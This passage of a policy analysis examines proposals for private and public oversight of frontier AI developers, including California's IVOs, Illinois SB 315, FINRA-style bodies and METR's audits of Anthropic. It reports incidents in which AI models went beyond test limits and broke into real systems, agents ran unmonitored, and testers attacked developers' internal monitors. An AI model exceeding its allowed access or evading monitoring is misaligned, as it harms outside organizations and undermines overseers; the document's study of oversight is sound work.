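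The public won't learn much about AI developers from the annual reports. The reports must summarize the IVO's standards and methods and list changes to its funding, governance and application. They don't have to include how many developers the IVO assessed, how many fell short or what was wrong. TRUSTe's complaint tables, though flawed, do include the number of cases. An IVO may also redact trade secrets and security matters, but must explain each redaction and keep the full text for five years.

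An IVO barely fits the definition of an enforcement body used so far. It checks, but the law gives it no way to discipline a developer and no duty to handle complaints or refer anyone to a public authority. It looks more like the assessors of toys and medical devices that ACUS described, except that the makers of those products often need an assessment to sell them. SB 813 expressly allows developers to build and release AI systems in California without an assessment.

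### The protection that lawmakers took out

An early draft of the bill was much stronger. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which collects the official summaries of each version, the draft would have had the attorney general approve private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for three years at a time. These organizations would have certified AI models and applications, and decertified any that stopped meeting their requirements. Each applicant would have needed a plan for dealing with dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that escape their developers' control.

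That draft gave developers a good reason to seek certification. If someone sued over an injury or property damage, the court would presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the person suing produced enough evidence to rebut that presumption.

Suppose criminals use a certified model to shut down a hospital's computers and a patient is harmed. Under the early draft, the developer would start the case with a presumption in its favor, which the patient would have to overcome. Under the law as passed, the developer can show the court that an auditor checked its system. That audit is relevant but not conclusive, and the court decides how much weight to give it.

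Dropping the presumption made a bad certificate less harmful, because a lenient auditor can no longer give legal protection. It also removed the main reason to buy a certificate, whereas children's privacy programs can still offer their members a legal benefit. Demand for IVOs will have to come from elsewhere, perhaps from customers, insurers or later laws that make audits compulsory.

### A registry of auditors, and the argument over SB 813

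SB 813's companion bill, AB 1405, was meant to set up a state registry of independent AI auditors. The registry would list the auditors in business, and the IVO title would identify the most expert. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for a hearing on July 1, describes IVOs as "effectively super-auditors". At that point SB 813 could take effect only if AB 1405 also passed, and AB 1405 was waiting in the Senate's appropriations committee. The final text of SB 813 has no such condition, so IVOs can exist without the registry.

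The July version would also have created a seven-member state commission to write two sets of safety standards, one for complying with state law and another for developers that wanted to show they did substantially better than the law required. Most of the recorded arguments for and against SB 813 concern this version.

Supporters thought California had to decide who was qualified to audit AI before it could require audits. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told the committee that no reliable standards existed for who was qualified to test advanced systems. The group also favored leaving technical details to a standing body, because rules written into a statute might be obsolete before they took effect. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organization, praised having the state choose the goals and accredited experts check whether AI systems met them.

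The California Chamber of Commerce replied that no seven people could know enough about health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. The chamber was also unsure whether the commission's standards would be advice or, in practice, rules. TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, objected that Ohio and Connecticut were working on similar schemes based on different assumptions, which could leave developers with several incompatible sets of "best practices".

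Lawmakers largely addressed the chamber's objection by dropping the commission and its two sets of standards. The Senate first passed the bill 31 to 7 and approved the final version 37 to 0. TechNet's complaint about conflicting state schemes still applies, but it matters less because developers can ignore California's scheme.

According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, no bill requiring independent audits of AI systems had become law in the state by July 2026, despite several attempts. An early version of California's 2025 law on frontier AI would have required large developers to hire an auditor every year and give it whatever materials it reasonably needed. The version that passed requires them to publish and follow a safety framework, but does not require them to hire an auditor.

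The committee traced these failures to the lack of a framework for deciding who may audit. It drew on a letter against AB 1405 in which the Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade associations called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent". They had a point, but their argument is circular. Few people will become AI auditors while nobody has to hire one, and the shortage of auditors is then used as a reason not to require audits.

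### Compulsory audits in Illinois and Congress

In May 2026, Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315, which applies to developers that build the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the act. The auditor gets all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, and a later section examines the practical limits of this power. The audit report must describe any material departure from the law and assess the developer's internal controls. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can read the report, and the developer must publish a summary. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, and Governor JB Pritzker had signaled that he would sign it.

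In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan bill that would build on the same idea nationally and also uses the name IVO. Large frontier developers would have to retain a licensed IVO twice a year. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests AI models, would issue the licenses. It would also receive the audit results, refer possible violations to the attorney general and discipline IVOs that broke the rules.

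Both measures guarantee auditors some business, which SB 813 doesn't. But as the committee describes them, the developer still hires the auditor and can shop around for a lenient one, as factories could in Gujarat. The federal draft deals with this better than the Illinois bill because CAISI could revoke an IVO's license, although it would first have to find out that an audit was false.

### Regulatory markets

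Before these bills, Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed making firms buy oversight from competing private suppliers. They set out the idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and developed it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023).

In a regulatory market, the government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and requires companies to buy regulatory services from private regulators. The regulators compete on how they achieve those outcomes, so one might inspect a developer's records while another builds software to monitor the developer's models. Proponents hope the chance of profit will bring regulation money and talent that government agencies can't attract.

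*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* distinguishes its proposal from self-regulation because the government, rather than the industry, sets the outcomes. This does differ from a trade association writing its own code, but the regulated company still chooses and pays its regulator, so the conflict of interest remains. The old audits in Gujarat were unreliable even though the government set the pollution limits.

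The design therefore depends on how well the government can measure the outcomes for itself. It could check air pollution fairly easily by taking its own sample. Rare disasters would be much harder, because a lax regulator and a strict one might both go years without an accident. Hadfield and Clark don't expect regulatory markets to work in all circumstances, and part of *Regulatory Markets* covers what governments must do to oversee them.

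### Certification in exchange for protection from lawsuits

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes voluntary private oversight, with rewards for developers that accept it. A government commission would license several private bodies, each with its own standards for safety and security. A developer could apply to one of them for certification and would then face annual audits.

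In return, people harmed by somebody else's misuse of the developer's models could not sue the developer. They could still sue if the harm came from the developer's own failure. In Ball's example, a model escapes from a test and starts defrauding people, and its developer could and probably should be liable. The protection would also lapse if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and the private body could revoke it if the developer broke the standards.

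Ball was a fellow at Fathom, the organization that later sponsored SB 813, and the bill's early version followed a similar plan. It gave developers less protection, because plaintiffs could overcome its presumption of reasonable care in court. Ball's plan would prevent most lawsuits over misuse.

Ball defends the protection by comparing AI to telephones and electricity. A fraud victim can't sue the phone company just because the fraudster used a phone. Ball argues that AI is becoming a similar foundation for other activity, and that without a special scheme, judges and juries with no expertise will write the first safety standards for it. He acknowledges that many of the older industries are among the most heavily regulated in the United States. Phone and power companies can't opt out of that regulation, whereas an AI developer could decline certification and accept the risk of lawsuits.

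How many developers would join depends on how often courts hold them liable for misuse. Few will accept audits for protection from liability that courts rarely impose. If courts often impose it, developers will join, but victims will lose a lot of compensation in exchange for the audits. The scheme is most attractive when liability is uncertain, as it is now, because a developer may accept audits to avoid a risk it can't estimate.

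Ball wants several private bodies so that none can keep adding costly rules, and so that some can specialize, for instance in models whose code anyone can download. But competition could also lower standards. The main safeguard is that the commission would periodically audit each body and could revoke its license for ignoring a developer's breaches. Its effectiveness would depend largely on how strictly the commission used these powers, and the periodic reviews of privacy accountability agents have not been demanding.

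### Four plans modeled on FINRA

In 2026, attention shifted to a single national body. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, recounts proposing a federally supervised SRO for AI in April. In June, Google published a framework that used the FINRA structure and called the new body a "FARO". Google's plan would also cover foreign models. Eventually, each country would test its own companies' models and accept other countries' approvals.

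In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published an essay in favor of an industry-funded standards body under federal supervision. He wanted it running by the end of the year. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the essay won rare public praise from competitors, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would be modeled on FINRA and report to the SEC. The White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan.

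Developers had a practical reason to want a settled system, because a company that can suddenly lose a product may prefer a regulator with known rules, even a strict one. The Commerce Department had just used export controls to make Anthropic disable a new model, Fable 5, and the White House had put similar pressure on OpenAI. Both restrictions ended after informal negotiations.

Thomas notes that these plans broadly agree on setting standards that a model must meet before release, but don't specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. Thomas's own design covers most of what the other plans leave out.

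**Membership.** Every company with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations would have to join. Only a few models on the market in July 2026 met that threshold. Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but could not vote on them. The supervising agency would control the threshold, because existing members would be tempted to set it to their own advantage.

Independent members would outnumber industry members on the board by two or three. A new independent member would need majority support from both groups, and the supervising agency could veto the choice. Thomas cites the public majority on FINRA's board as a precedent, but FINRA has since asked to end that majority.

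**Rules.** The SRO would draft rules and the supervising agency would approve them. The agency could demand a rule on a given subject by a deadline, and write its own if the SRO's response was inadequate. As in the model by DeMarzo and colleagues, this works only as long as the SRO believes the agency would step in and write the rule.

Examiners would look at how a developer chose its data, trained its models and monitored them after release. Models used only inside the company would also have to pass safety tests. The SRO could order extra testing or closer monitoring, while the supervising agency would handle suspensions and large fines. Developers could appeal to the SRO's board, then to the agency and finally to a federal court. A later section discusses whether the Constitution allows a private body to do all this.

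Thomas expects developers to support enforcement because each will want its rivals examined. Rivals police each other well in advertising, but the Nasdaq dealers protected a practice they all profited from. AI developers might similarly tolerate any risky shortcut they all take.

### A charge on computing

The most original part of Thomas's design is that the SRO would charge the companies that supply computing power, rather than the developers. Those companies would pass the cost on to their customers. The SRO would set its budget with the supervising agency's approval, and the law would fix a minimum and maximum charge as a share of spending on computing.

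This is a levy, like the one on British advertising. A developer couldn't reduce it by threatening to leave, and everyone who uses computing would contribute, including companies running foreign or freely downloadable models. The minimum would also protect the SRO if the industry tried to underfund it.

The proposal doesn't name a rate. For example, charging 0.1%, the rate British advertisers pay, on $100 billion of computing would raise $100 million a year. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, so this would pay for about 100 engineers if the SRO spent it on nothing else.

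The levy would separate the payer from the overseen company less fully than the British one does, because Google both rents out computing and builds frontier models. One part of its business would collect the charge while the SRO examined another. Large platforms' direct payments to the ASA have a similar weakness.

Thomas concedes that Congress could give an ordinary government agency the same advantages through industry funding, high salaries and faster procedures. The argument for an SRO is that Congress has never given an agency all three, but has given them to private bodies several times, in fields including finance and the electricity grid. This argument relies on what Congress has done before, so it would lose its force if Congress became alarmed enough about AI to act differently.

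### A regulator like the aviation authority

In June 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the government itself to regulate AI developers. In an essay quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, he describes the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft, as the best model for regulating AI. Companies would have to put their most powerful models through testing and auditing, and they could not release a model that failed to meet high safety standards, or would have to withdraw it if it was already on the market.

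Under Amodei's plan, private bodies would still do much of the oversight. A qualified third party would test each model above a certain size for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over the AI, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Unlike Ball's plan, Amodei's wouldn't let developers opt out, and unlike Thomas's, it wouldn't let the industry write the rules.

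Anthropic published a more detailed framework alongside the essay. Under it, an evaluator would see a developer's unredacted risk report, question its staff and use its most capable models. The evaluator would then publish a review, including any disagreement with the developer's risk estimate and any redactions it thought unjustified. California's IVOs have no duty to publish their findings.

The framework also goes further than SB 813 in reducing evaluators' financial dependence on individual developers. It suggests that the government could fund evaluators, or that developers could pay into a common pool. But each developer would still choose its own evaluator, so it could prefer one with a reputation for leniency.

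### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

By September 2026, the White House had drafted an executive order for a body run jointly by government and industry, but the draft hadn't won enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had reportedly advised President Trump against an industry standards body, according to *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026).

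Anthropic, OpenAI and Google began discussing an AI safety standards body before Amodei publicly called on AI companies to coordinate their testing and auditing, The Information reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that the work was under way, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

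Nine days later, the plan had a tentative name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and did not include government oversight. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch the group by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

The fullest public account of that report is Li's Chinese-language article for the financial news site Wallstreetcn, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. Li adds that Jensen Huang of Nvidia had also opposed new rules, and that the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

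Li lists four planned jobs for the new authority: supporting outside testing of models before release, writing rules for reporting safety and security incidents, spelling out how developers should carry out their existing voluntary promises, and certifying auditors. The companies hadn't decided whether the authority would test models itself. Some people in the working group thought CAISI lacked the resources to do all the testing needed.

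The authority would also set the criteria for which models need evaluation. Thomas wanted to keep that decision away from the industry because it determines who bears the costs. At first the evaluations probably wouldn't cover Meta or many developers of freely downloadable models, though these developers could be included later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry fear instead that the founders' standards will become a barrier to smaller competitors who had no part in writing them.

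Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would also be the main customers of the auditors that their organization certified, so an auditor that was too strict for all three might lose its certification as well as its clients. An independent board could prevent this, but the membership rules and leadership were still undecided in late September.

Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who was President Biden's science adviser, were among the people discussed for senior positions. Beth Barnes, founder of the AI evaluation group METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, were possible scientific advisers. Some of the people under discussion hadn't been approached. So few people have worked on testing these models that it may be hard to find experts with no ties to the founders, as Christiano's two roles suggest.

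The companies based their plan on FINRA, whose power comes from a law that requires brokers to join and an agency that can punish it for failing to enforce the rules. The Standards Authority would have neither, so it would be closer to the voluntary dealers' association of 1936 or the chemical industry's Responsible Care program, which both worked poorly. Stan reports that the companies had not specified the authority's enforcement powers.

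AI developers already have a voluntary body, the Frontier Model Forum, which coordinates risk management among its members. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded it. According to an article in Lawfare, nearly every major American developer is a member, with the exception of Elon Musk's xAI, but the forum lacks legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight. The new authority, as planned in September, would also lack all three. Its advantage over the forum would be a wider job, especially if it tested models itself.

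*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a policy paper from the American advocacy group ARI, argues that companies that might benefit from weak oversight can't write the rules that bind them. ARI wants the companies' expertise to inform the rules, but wants government to set mandatory, enforceable standards. It notes that developers had weakened some of their own safety commitments over the previous year. Defenders of the Standards Authority can answer that the companies asked for federal oversight first and didn't get it. Common standards for reporting incidents would be useful even from a voluntary body, and a later law could make them binding.

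The table compares the schemes. Where a plan leaves something open, the entry is marked as undecided.

| Scheme | Who pays | Who may join or leave | Who supervises | Sanction on a developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's IVOs (law) | The developer assessed | Hiring one is optional | Government Operations Agency | None |
| Illinois SB 315 (passed by the legislature) | The developer, which hires the auditor | Yearly audit compulsory; developer picks the auditor | State officials can read the reports | Public summary of the findings |
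| Great American AI Act (draft) | The developer, which hires the IVO | Audit twice a year compulsory; developer picks a licensed IVO | CAISI | Referral to the attorney general |
| Regulatory markets | The regulated company | Must buy from one regulator, but can choose which | The government that sets the outcomes | Depends on the regulator |
| Ball's certification | Probably the certified developer | Voluntary; several bodies to choose from | A government commission | Loss of protection from lawsuits |
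| Google's and Hassabis's plans | Industry | Meant to cover foreign models too | Federal government | Undecided |
| Plan linked to Bessent | Undecided | Undecided | SEC | Undecided |
| Thomas's SRO | Computing suppliers, through a levy | Compulsory above a size threshold | An agency built from CAISI | Extra testing or monitoring; the agency can suspend models and impose fines |
| Amodei's and Anthropic's plan | Developers, a common pool or government | Compulsory for the most powerful models | A federal regulator like the FAA | Release blocked or reversed |
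| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Undecided | Undecided | No government body | Undecided |

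## Could a private overseer see enough of an AI developer to judge it?

A private overseer that waited for complaints would miss the most serious breaches at an AI developer, because these can happen in training or internal use, where only employees see them. Inspecting the developer reveals more than waiting for complaints. In 2026 the evaluation group METR had enough access to Anthropic to find a discrepancy between the company's public statements and what it wrote privately. But Anthropic controlled which evidence METR could publish, and no auditor can yet rule out that a developer is deceiving it.

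### Who could complain

Rivals complain effectively about advertisements because the claim is in plain sight. Much of what could go wrong at an AI developer is not.

| Who might notice | What they can see | What they usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Users | What released products say and do | Training, internal models, near misses |
| Rival developers | The same products, which they have the skill to test | Whether the developer followed its own safety procedures |
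| Outside researchers | Released models, and sometimes unreleased ones on the developer's terms | Whatever the developer doesn't share |
| Organizations a model has harmed | Signs of a break-in on their own systems | Which model did it, and why |
| Employees | Their own part of the company's work | Projects the company keeps from them |

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks into four groups: deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by the AI, poor information security, and social effects such as addiction or encouragement of self-harm. Users and their families could report many of the social effects, and errors that hurt them directly, such as false medical advice. They are much less likely to learn that somebody has stolen a model or used it to plan an attack.

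Users can't report on a model they have never used. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's models as of July 15, deals partly with an unreleased one it calls Model 2. It also discloses failures that no customer could have noticed, and outsiders know about them because Anthropic chose to describe them. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic trained a model directly on misaligned behavior (behavior its developers don't want) during a production run. In another case, agents with access to sensitive resources ran without restrictions or monitoring.

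Outside testers can catch some dangerous behavior if the developer gives them a less restricted model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In nine of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the test and affected real people and organizations. The institute noticed this and published a report. The model it tested lacked the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models, so ordinary users might never have seen the same behavior.

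### What employees can report

Employees are best placed to complain about a developer, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report internally and tell them each month what the company is doing about their report.

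That list of recipients doesn't include private overseers. An employee who took a concern to one of California's IVOs, or to the planned Standards Authority, would have to rely on some other protection. Lawmakers could easily add overseers to the list. They could also extend the protection to engineers who don't work on safety but may be the first to see a problem in training.

Employees may still keep quiet for financial reasons, since many own shares in the company they would be reporting. Until 2024, OpenAI used exit agreements to threaten departing employees with the loss of shares they had already earned if they criticized the company. OpenAI dropped those terms after journalists reported them.

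### Four incidents in 481 million transcripts

Sometimes nobody inside the company notices a problem either. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests built by an outside partner. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet.

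Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, which record what a model did, and disclosed them on July 30, 2026. The search missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found it in August while assembling transcripts for an outside review by METR, before METR had read any of them.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A person reading one a minute would need about 4,000 working years to read them all. Software flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

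Random rechecks would be nearly useless here. They worked well on pollution readings in Gujarat because false readings were common enough for a small sample to catch many of them. If each of the four incidents filled one transcript, a random sample of a million transcripts would have less than a 1% chance of containing any of them. An overseer has to depend on a targeted search, and in this case a model from the family under investigation did much of the searching.

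An overseer can test whether the developer's own monitoring works. METR's *Updates* list two such tests in 2026. In March, a METR employee finished three weeks of attacking part of the system that monitors AI agents inside Anthropic. In October, METR published the results of a similar three-week test at OpenAI, done with a researcher from Redwood Research. Both tests found new weaknesses. Such testing seems a better use of a small overseer's time than reading transcripts, because one flaw in the monitoring could hide many incidents.

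### Four levels of assurance

An inspection deserves less trust the more its inspectors had to take on the developer's word. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how far an inspection can be trusted.

| Level | How much the auditor relies on the developer | What the auditor can conclude | Possible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Heavily | Mainly whether one system has the claimed properties | Yes, as the best of current practice |
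| AAL-2 | Less, with more access to non-public information | How well the company as a whole handles its risks | Proposed as a near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Less again, with fewer assumptions left unchecked | As AAL-2, with more confidence and across more of the company | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | Hardly at all | That the developer isn't deceiving the auditor about anything important | Not yet |

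An auditor with a higher level of access could interview staff and examine governance records, the inside of the models, the training process and how the developer divides computing power between projects. The auditor might read the most sensitive material only at the developer's offices, or get an AI-written summary of it.

Even an overseer with enough access would need to keep its findings current, because developers change their models so often that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine slow-moving matters, such as governance, in depth at intervals, and to do extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident. Software would monitor for changes in between. Auditors would state the conditions under which each finding held, and the finding would lapse once those conditions no longer applied.

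Most assessments today fall well short of this. According to Brundage and colleagues, they rely on public information and on products anyone can use. Readers often can't tell what conditions a test was run under, or whether somebody softened or withheld a bad result. Developers that give outsiders more access usually do so under private contracts, and can heavily influence the timing, the scope and what gets published. Several of the people behind the proposal work for organizations that would sell or perform such audits, so they have an interest in finding the present system inadequate, but their description fits the published cases.

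The record of financial oversight suggests that AAL-4 matters most when a firm is dishonest. FINRA's examiners missed Bernard Madoff's fraud while relying on his own records. METR acknowledged the same weakness in its own work when it published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), saying its practices would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review.

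### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR had very different access in its two recent assessments of Anthropic. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

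Jurkovic and colleagues tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low in July 2026. They relied mainly on the limits of the models' abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They thought Anthropic's report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and they weren't sure its methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence did.

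In its November assessment, which went much deeper, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters because very fast progress could leave too little time for safety work. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, and that they held about 15 interviews. The data METR saw included computing use in each area of training, test scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one, according to METR's own list, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

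METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. According to Bot Mutiny, the main estimate, from a combined index of test scores, was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%, but called that guess substantially uncertain too.

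Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report says that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, including estimates of progress in algorithms and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers. That could be dangerous, so the reason is respectable, but a company that only wanted to protect its lead could give the same one.

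METR did have the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. It used that right and listed the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss. People who saw a TRUSTe seal had no such warning that information was missing.

Access to the private version of Anthropic's August report let METR check at least one public claim. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was above two, but considered the estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

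The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because a factor of two is a warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not see the unredacted assessment, read the public version as showing that Anthropic had crossed it. A few days before Cotra wrote, Anthropic had said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

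In an earlier review, in May, METR (2026) accepted that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, but found that Anthropic's evidence didn't establish this. For instance, Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR endorsed the company's conclusion about risk in May, October and November, and criticized the argument for it in at least two of the three reviews. An evaluator anxious to keep its access might behave this way, but so would an honest one looking at models that weren't yet very dangerous. The real test of METR's independence will come when it thinks a model is too risky to use.

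### How evaluators are paid

METR doesn't take payment from developers for its assessments, but it does accept free tokens, the units of text by which developers charge for the use of their models. METR acknowledges that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it tokens and access, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Its cash comes from other sources, and in August 2026 it reported in its list of updates that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

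In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. Tokens are the main thing developers sell, so a gift of tokens has cash value. Some of METR's money also has links to Anthropic. A recent $10 million came through a program at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Coefficient Giving, whose main donors have invested in Anthropic, funded that program. Coefficient's former chief executive works at Anthropic and is married to its president. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it shares a building with some of them.

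The tokens are probably the weakest part of this criticism. *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that thieves used $600,000 worth of METR's credits before anyone noticed. That is less than 1% of the $71 million, so METR could replace a gift of that size, though it may use far more credits in total.

Access would be harder to replace. SE Gyges points out that Anthropic can simply ask METR to leave, and METR admits that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies. An evaluator that depends on access has much the same reason to be lenient as an auditor that depends on fees. In the earlier inequality, F would stand for the loss of access.

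Anthropic tightened some of its terms in October. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Anthropic gave a METR team access similar to an employee's. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reports that, unlike in the October review, Anthropic has no veto over the team's published risk analysis. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still require the team to redact certain sensitive findings.

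A nonprofit with generous donors can refuse fees, but a commercial auditor has to charge somebody, and California's IVOs may charge the developers they assess. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships and would standardize contracts so that developers can't shop for a favorable auditor. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

### The FrontierMath dispute

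A dispute in 2025 showed how secret funding can damage trust in an evaluation even if nobody cheats. Epoch AI, a research organization, had commissioned mathematicians to write hundreds of very hard, unpublished problems for a test called FrontierMath. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch disclosed at the same time that OpenAI had paid for the test.

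Some of the mathematicians had not known who was paying. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions, which would have let it train a model on the answers. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch admitted that Epoch should have been more open, and said its contract had prevented it from revealing OpenAI's role before the launch. Epoch relied on a verbal promise that OpenAI would not train on the problems, and was holding back a separate set to check the results.

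Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician on the project, believed OpenAI's score was honest but couldn't vouch for it until Epoch had run its own test. In April 2025, Epoch tested the public release of o3 and got about 10%. The result didn't prove that OpenAI had cheated, because the released model differed from the one in the announcement, and OpenAI had probably used more computing power and a different set of problems.

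OpenAI was the customer for the test, was one of the developers tested, and had the answers. For a time, its contract kept secret that it was the customer. The right to disclose restrictions, which METR had at Anthropic, would have removed much of the problem and would have harmed OpenAI very little if its score was sound.

### How many organizations could do the work?

Probably around ten organizations have relevant experience auditing AI, though nobody keeps a register of qualified auditors. METR and Redwood Research have tested developers' internal monitoring. Anthropic works with SecureBio and Accenture. The research groups Apollo Research and Transluce study how advanced models behave, and the British and American governments each have a testing body. A few more organizations could reasonably be included. But some specialize, as SecureBio does in biological risks, so a developer looking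 for someone to judge every major danger would have far fewer to choose from.

SE Gyges argues that METR, with about 35 employees, is much too small to check a company with thousands. Whether this is right depends on how deep the check goes. The November assessment took about half a year of one person's time. If evaluators examined five developers twice a year for each of the four dangers in Dario Amodei's plan, and each assessment took as much work as that one, the 40 assessments would take about 21 people working full time. Several small organizations could manage that between them, but they couldn't also watch each developer continuously or follow up every incident.

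Developers often want to hire the people who can do this work. According to Bot Mutiny, one member of METR's team for the November assessment had discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. People also move the other way. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Miles Brundage, who now runs an institute that promotes AI auditing, both used to work at OpenAI.

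Staff who move between AI developers and evaluators bring the evaluators knowledge they could hardly get elsewhere, but an evaluator who writes a harsh report may offend a future employer. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for moves in either direction, which would ease this conflict of interest but shrink the already small pool of experts.

### Making access a legal duty

Several of these weaknesses exist because developers grant access voluntarily, and a law could change that. Anthropic's June 2026 framework and Illinois's SB 315 would both give evaluators a right to see a developer's unpublished material.

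Partway through METR's November assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, according to Bot Mutiny. METR had not reached any conclusion on the question. It could have finished the check if the law had required Anthropic to provide the data. A law could also require developers to give the full version of an audit to a public authority, so that someone other than the developer and its evaluator could judge the redactions. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the unredacted November assessment now, by subpoena if necessary.

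The Illinois bill's limit to "reasonably necessary" materials is a practical weakness. An auditor can't ask for a document without knowing that it exists, and the developer will usually have the first say on what is necessary. Anthropic overlooked one batch of transcripts in its first search, apparently by accident. An auditor who wasn't told about such a batch would probably not have asked for it.

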